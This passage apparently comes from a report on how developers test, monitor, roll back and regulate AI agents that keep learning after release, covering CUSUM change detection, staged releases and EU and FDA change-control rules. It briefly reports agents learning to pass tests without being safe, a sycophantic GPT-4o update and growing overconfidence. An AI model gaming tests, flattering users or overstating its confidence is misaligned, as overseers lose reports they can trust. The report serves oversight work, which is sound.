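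Evaluators would estimate how likely ordinary use is to produce an undesirable profile, how easily an attacker could produce one, and how extreme the agent's capabilities and propensities could become. They would also try to forecast how a particular agent will change. For both purposes, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to build simulated deployments, which would work roughly like this:

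1. Evaluators start many copies of the released agent.
2. Each copy works through a long series of tasks. Evaluators can write the tasks in advance, simulated users can react to what the agent does, or the agent can choose its own.
3. The copy receives feedback and updates itself as it would in deployment.
4. At regular intervals, evaluators suspend its learning and test its capabilities and propensities.
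5. The records from all the copies train a monitor to predict later test results from an agent's current state and upcoming tasks.

A developer could fully retest a simple agent after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user, because there would be too many versions and abilities to test.

Simulated deployments can show that a bad outcome is possible, but no number of good runs can rule one out, because they can miss rare outcomes. If ordinary use turns 1% of copies harmful, a trial with 100 copies has a 37% chance of including no harmful ones, and with 300 copies the chance is still 5%. Some systems also settle into one of several very different states. In the earlier experiment with agents that wrote answers back to a store of mostly false records, only 39 of 220 stores largely cleaned themselves.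 An evaluator who watched only five runs would have had a 38% chance of seeing no store clean itself.

Forecasts fail if updates make small differences grow. Suppose two copies of an agent differ by 0.01 points on some test and each update multiplies the difference by 1.1. After 50 updates they differ by more than 1 point, and after 100 by more than 100. If each update multiplied the difference by 0.9, it would almost vanish. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend update rules that shrink such differences, and limits on how much experience an agent accumulates so that forecasts stay reliable. Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiments, and they acknowledge that only evidence can show how serious these obstacles are. They suggest gathering it first from current agents that learn through their context and memory.

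### Small losses that pass every test

Suppose the coding agent succeeds on 80% of tasks at release, and each update lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points. Its developer compares every version with the previous one, using a test that can only detect a loss of 1 point or more. Every update passes, and after 50 updates the agent succeeds on only 70% of tasks. With a new version every five hours, as in Cursor's loop at its fastest, this would take about ten days. If the developer also compared each version with the original release, the test would detect the loss at the fifth update. Losses can accumulate in the same way during training when the anchor moves.

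Making the test sensitive enough to detect each small loss would require a large number of tasks. To measure a 1-point difference with a typical error of half a point, the developer needs about 12,800 tasks for each version if the versions receive separate tasks. Measuring a 0.2-point difference at the same relative precision takes 320,000. Giving both versions the same tasks lowers these numbers, because the versions will usually succeed or fail on the same tasks. About 150 tasks per version are enough to detect a 10-point difference from the released version.

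The developer should keep a working copy of the released checkpoint as well as its old test score. If the agent's work changes, the developer can test both the released checkpoint and the current version on the new tasks. If both do badly, the tasks are probably harder, but if only the current version does badly, that version has got worse. Safety needs its own tests and limits, because otherwise an improvement in coding could offset a drop in refusals in the overall score.

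Choosing the best of several checkpoints can also hide a loss. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, and the developer tests each on a different set of 400 tasks. Each score is typically off by 2 points, so maximisation bias raises the best score to about 83% on average. If the true rate of all ten had fallen to 77%, the best score would still be about 80%, and that checkpoint would look no worse than the release. The bias is smaller if all ten are tested on the same tasks. The developer can get a fair estimate by retesting the chosen checkpoint on tasks that were not used to choose it.

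### Tasks the agent never learns from

Held-out tasks are never used in training. For the coding agent, they might be bug reports from projects it has never worked on. They can show that it has lost an old skill, or that it has improved only on the kind of work it practises.

An agent that keeps learning can spoil these tasks by attempting them, because it might save a lesson during the test or its developer might later train on the session. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that frequent testing could teach a model to pass tests without making it safe. The developer can prevent this by testing a copy and deleting everything the copy learned. Even then, a developer who repeatedly keeps whichever version scores best will gradually fit the agent to the held-out tasks, and so needs to add new tasks periodically.

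Held-out tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

### Monitoring the agent at work

Tracking calibration over time is the most direct way to detect growing overconfidence. Before each task, the developer records the agent's stated chance of success, then records the result afterwards. Suppose average confidence rises from 70% in the first month to 85% in the fourth, while the agent continues to succeed on 65% of tasks. The gap between confidence and success has grown from 5 points to 20, and tracking the success rate alone would miss this. With 400 tasks a month, chance typically moves the success rate by only about 2.4 points, much less than the 15-point increase in the gap.

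This method requires reliable results, and a faulty edit counts as a success if the user keeps it. An agent that is too confident about rewriting and too doubtful about patching may also look well calibrated on average, so developers should track each approach separately. If the agent no longer uses an approach, a test copy can try it occasionally to provide new evidence.

Change detection looks for a lasting change in a stream of results. One common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total S of the evidence that failures have become more common:

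Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is 1 if task t fails and 0 if it succeeds, and k is a failure rate between the normal and unacceptable rates. The developer investigates when S reaches a chosen limit h.

Suppose the coding agent normally fails on 20% of tasks, a rate of 30% would be unacceptable, and k is 0.25. Each failure then adds 0.75 to the total and each success subtracts 0.25. At the normal rate, the total tends to fall by 0.05 per task, so it keeps returning to zero. At a 30% failure rate, it tends to rise by 0.05 per task. Because the total can't go below zero, a long run of past successes can't offset a new problem.

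The choice of h involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay:

| Alarm limit h | Average number of tasks before a false alarm | Average number of tasks to detect a rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 550 | 70 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 170 |
| 15 | 190,000 | 270 |

CUSUM can detect a modest, lasting decline that any single small test would probably miss. It is poor at detecting a rise in failures from 20% to 22%, because its running total still tends to fall. An alarm doesn't show whether the agent has got worse or its tasks have got harder, so the developer needs to run the released checkpoint on the same tasks to tell which.

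The system that Marín and Chaudhary propose can detect a change in the agent's tool calls before anyone knows whether its work was good, but it can't distinguish a harmful change from a useful one. Because running several such checks raises the risk of false alarms, the system makes each check stricter. Otherwise, ten independent checks that each have a 1% chance of a false alarm would have nearly a 10% chance of raising at least one. The system also extends the recent trend in a stability score along a straight line to estimate when the agent will cross a limit. This method would not have predicted the sudden jump in unsafe responses in Shao's refund simulation, although the design includes a check for trends that stop being linear.

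Developers might eventually also monitor the model's internals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines researchers identifying, say, 50 internal features responsible for refusals and checking after every update that they are intact. This could reveal damage before behaviour changes. But the Initiative notes that interpretability methods generally assume a fixed model, and that no mature method exists for following such features as a model learns.

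### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a new version goes first to perhaps 1% of users, then to 10%, and finally to everyone. At each stage, the developer compares it with the old version over the same period, so that any change in the work affects both. While most users still have the old version, this can reveal common failures that the tests didn't cover.

Rare failures can still get through a staged release. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a stage of 5,000 tasks has a 61% chance of including none. Faults that users enjoy can also get through, as happened with the GPT-4o update. A trial of a few days can't show what the agent will learn over the following months. If each user's agent has its own memory, there is no single new version to release in stages.

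Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, can stop a problem before anyone has found its cause. The developer should save weights, memory, instructions and tools together, because restoring only the weights leaves the old model reading any bad lessons in the current memory bank, while restoring only the memory keeps the changes from retraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring detailed logs of what a system has learned, which would help developers choose a safe version to restore. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when monitors find that an agent has become unpredictable.

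Rollback does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If the developer restarts learning from the same faulty feedback, the problem is likely to return.

### EU rules on learning systems

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain products, and systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. Article 15(4) (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove or minimise the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This covers part of the process behind recency-driven drift, in which an agent's choices shape the data it learns from. The article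 sets no numerical limit. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions, including Article 15.

Article 43(4) requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification (European Commission, *Article 43*). Changes in a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the initial assessment must have covered them.

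CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Those limits can act as a fixed baseline. If a provider commits to a success rate of at least 78%, an agent that starts at 80% and loses 0.2 percentage points per update will fall below 78% at the eleventh update. But for most of the listed uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves. They also decide how broad its scope is, so they could set generous limits.

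In an example from CERRE, a company regularly retrains a system for ranking job applicants on a sliding window of the latest 12 months of applications. The system's accuracy may then shift slightly between demographic groups, and it is unclear when routine retraining becomes a substantial modification. In another example, a hospital's system for estimating surgical risk receives an update that its provider had planned in advance. A separate system uses those risk scores to set alarm thresholds for patients on the ward. The alarm system may now perform worse even though nobody changed it, so keeping each system within its own limits doesn't ensure that the combination is safe.

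The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. It doesn't postpone Article 43 by name, but Article 43(4) has little practical effect before those dates because the rules that define high-risk systems also start then. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether months of gradual learning would count as such a change.

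### General-purpose agents under EU law

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would bring many general-purpose agents under these rules. A system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A general office agent also advertised for ranking job applicants would probably be covered, while a coding agent sold only for repairing ordinary software probably would not. These draft guidelines are not binding.

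CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline with which to compare later changes. An agent could also take on a high-risk task that nobody deployed it for, such as filtering job applicants. The Act can make a company responsible if it changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, but CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own actions. The status of staged releases is also uncertain, because the Act's exemption for testing before a system reaches the market excludes testing in real-world conditions.

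The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these rules depend on the models' capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Article 43(4) covers only high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation also gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider developed the underlying model. The office can order companies to provide access to those systems and to retain data, which could include logs of what an agent has learned.

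### The US approach to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what their effects will be. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. For example, the maker of a scan-reading program might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals, provided that its accuracy stays above a set level for every patient group.

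The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally enforceable. The guidance also covers only AI-enabled medical devices, so it doesn't apply to a general-purpose agent unless the agent is part of such a device.

Developers of other agents could still adopt the idea voluntarily. But they can't list in advance everything an agent will learn from its users, so their plan would have to specify how the agent may update itself, how far its test results may fall below those of the released version, and when to roll it back. The plan would protect only the kinds of behaviour that those tests measure.
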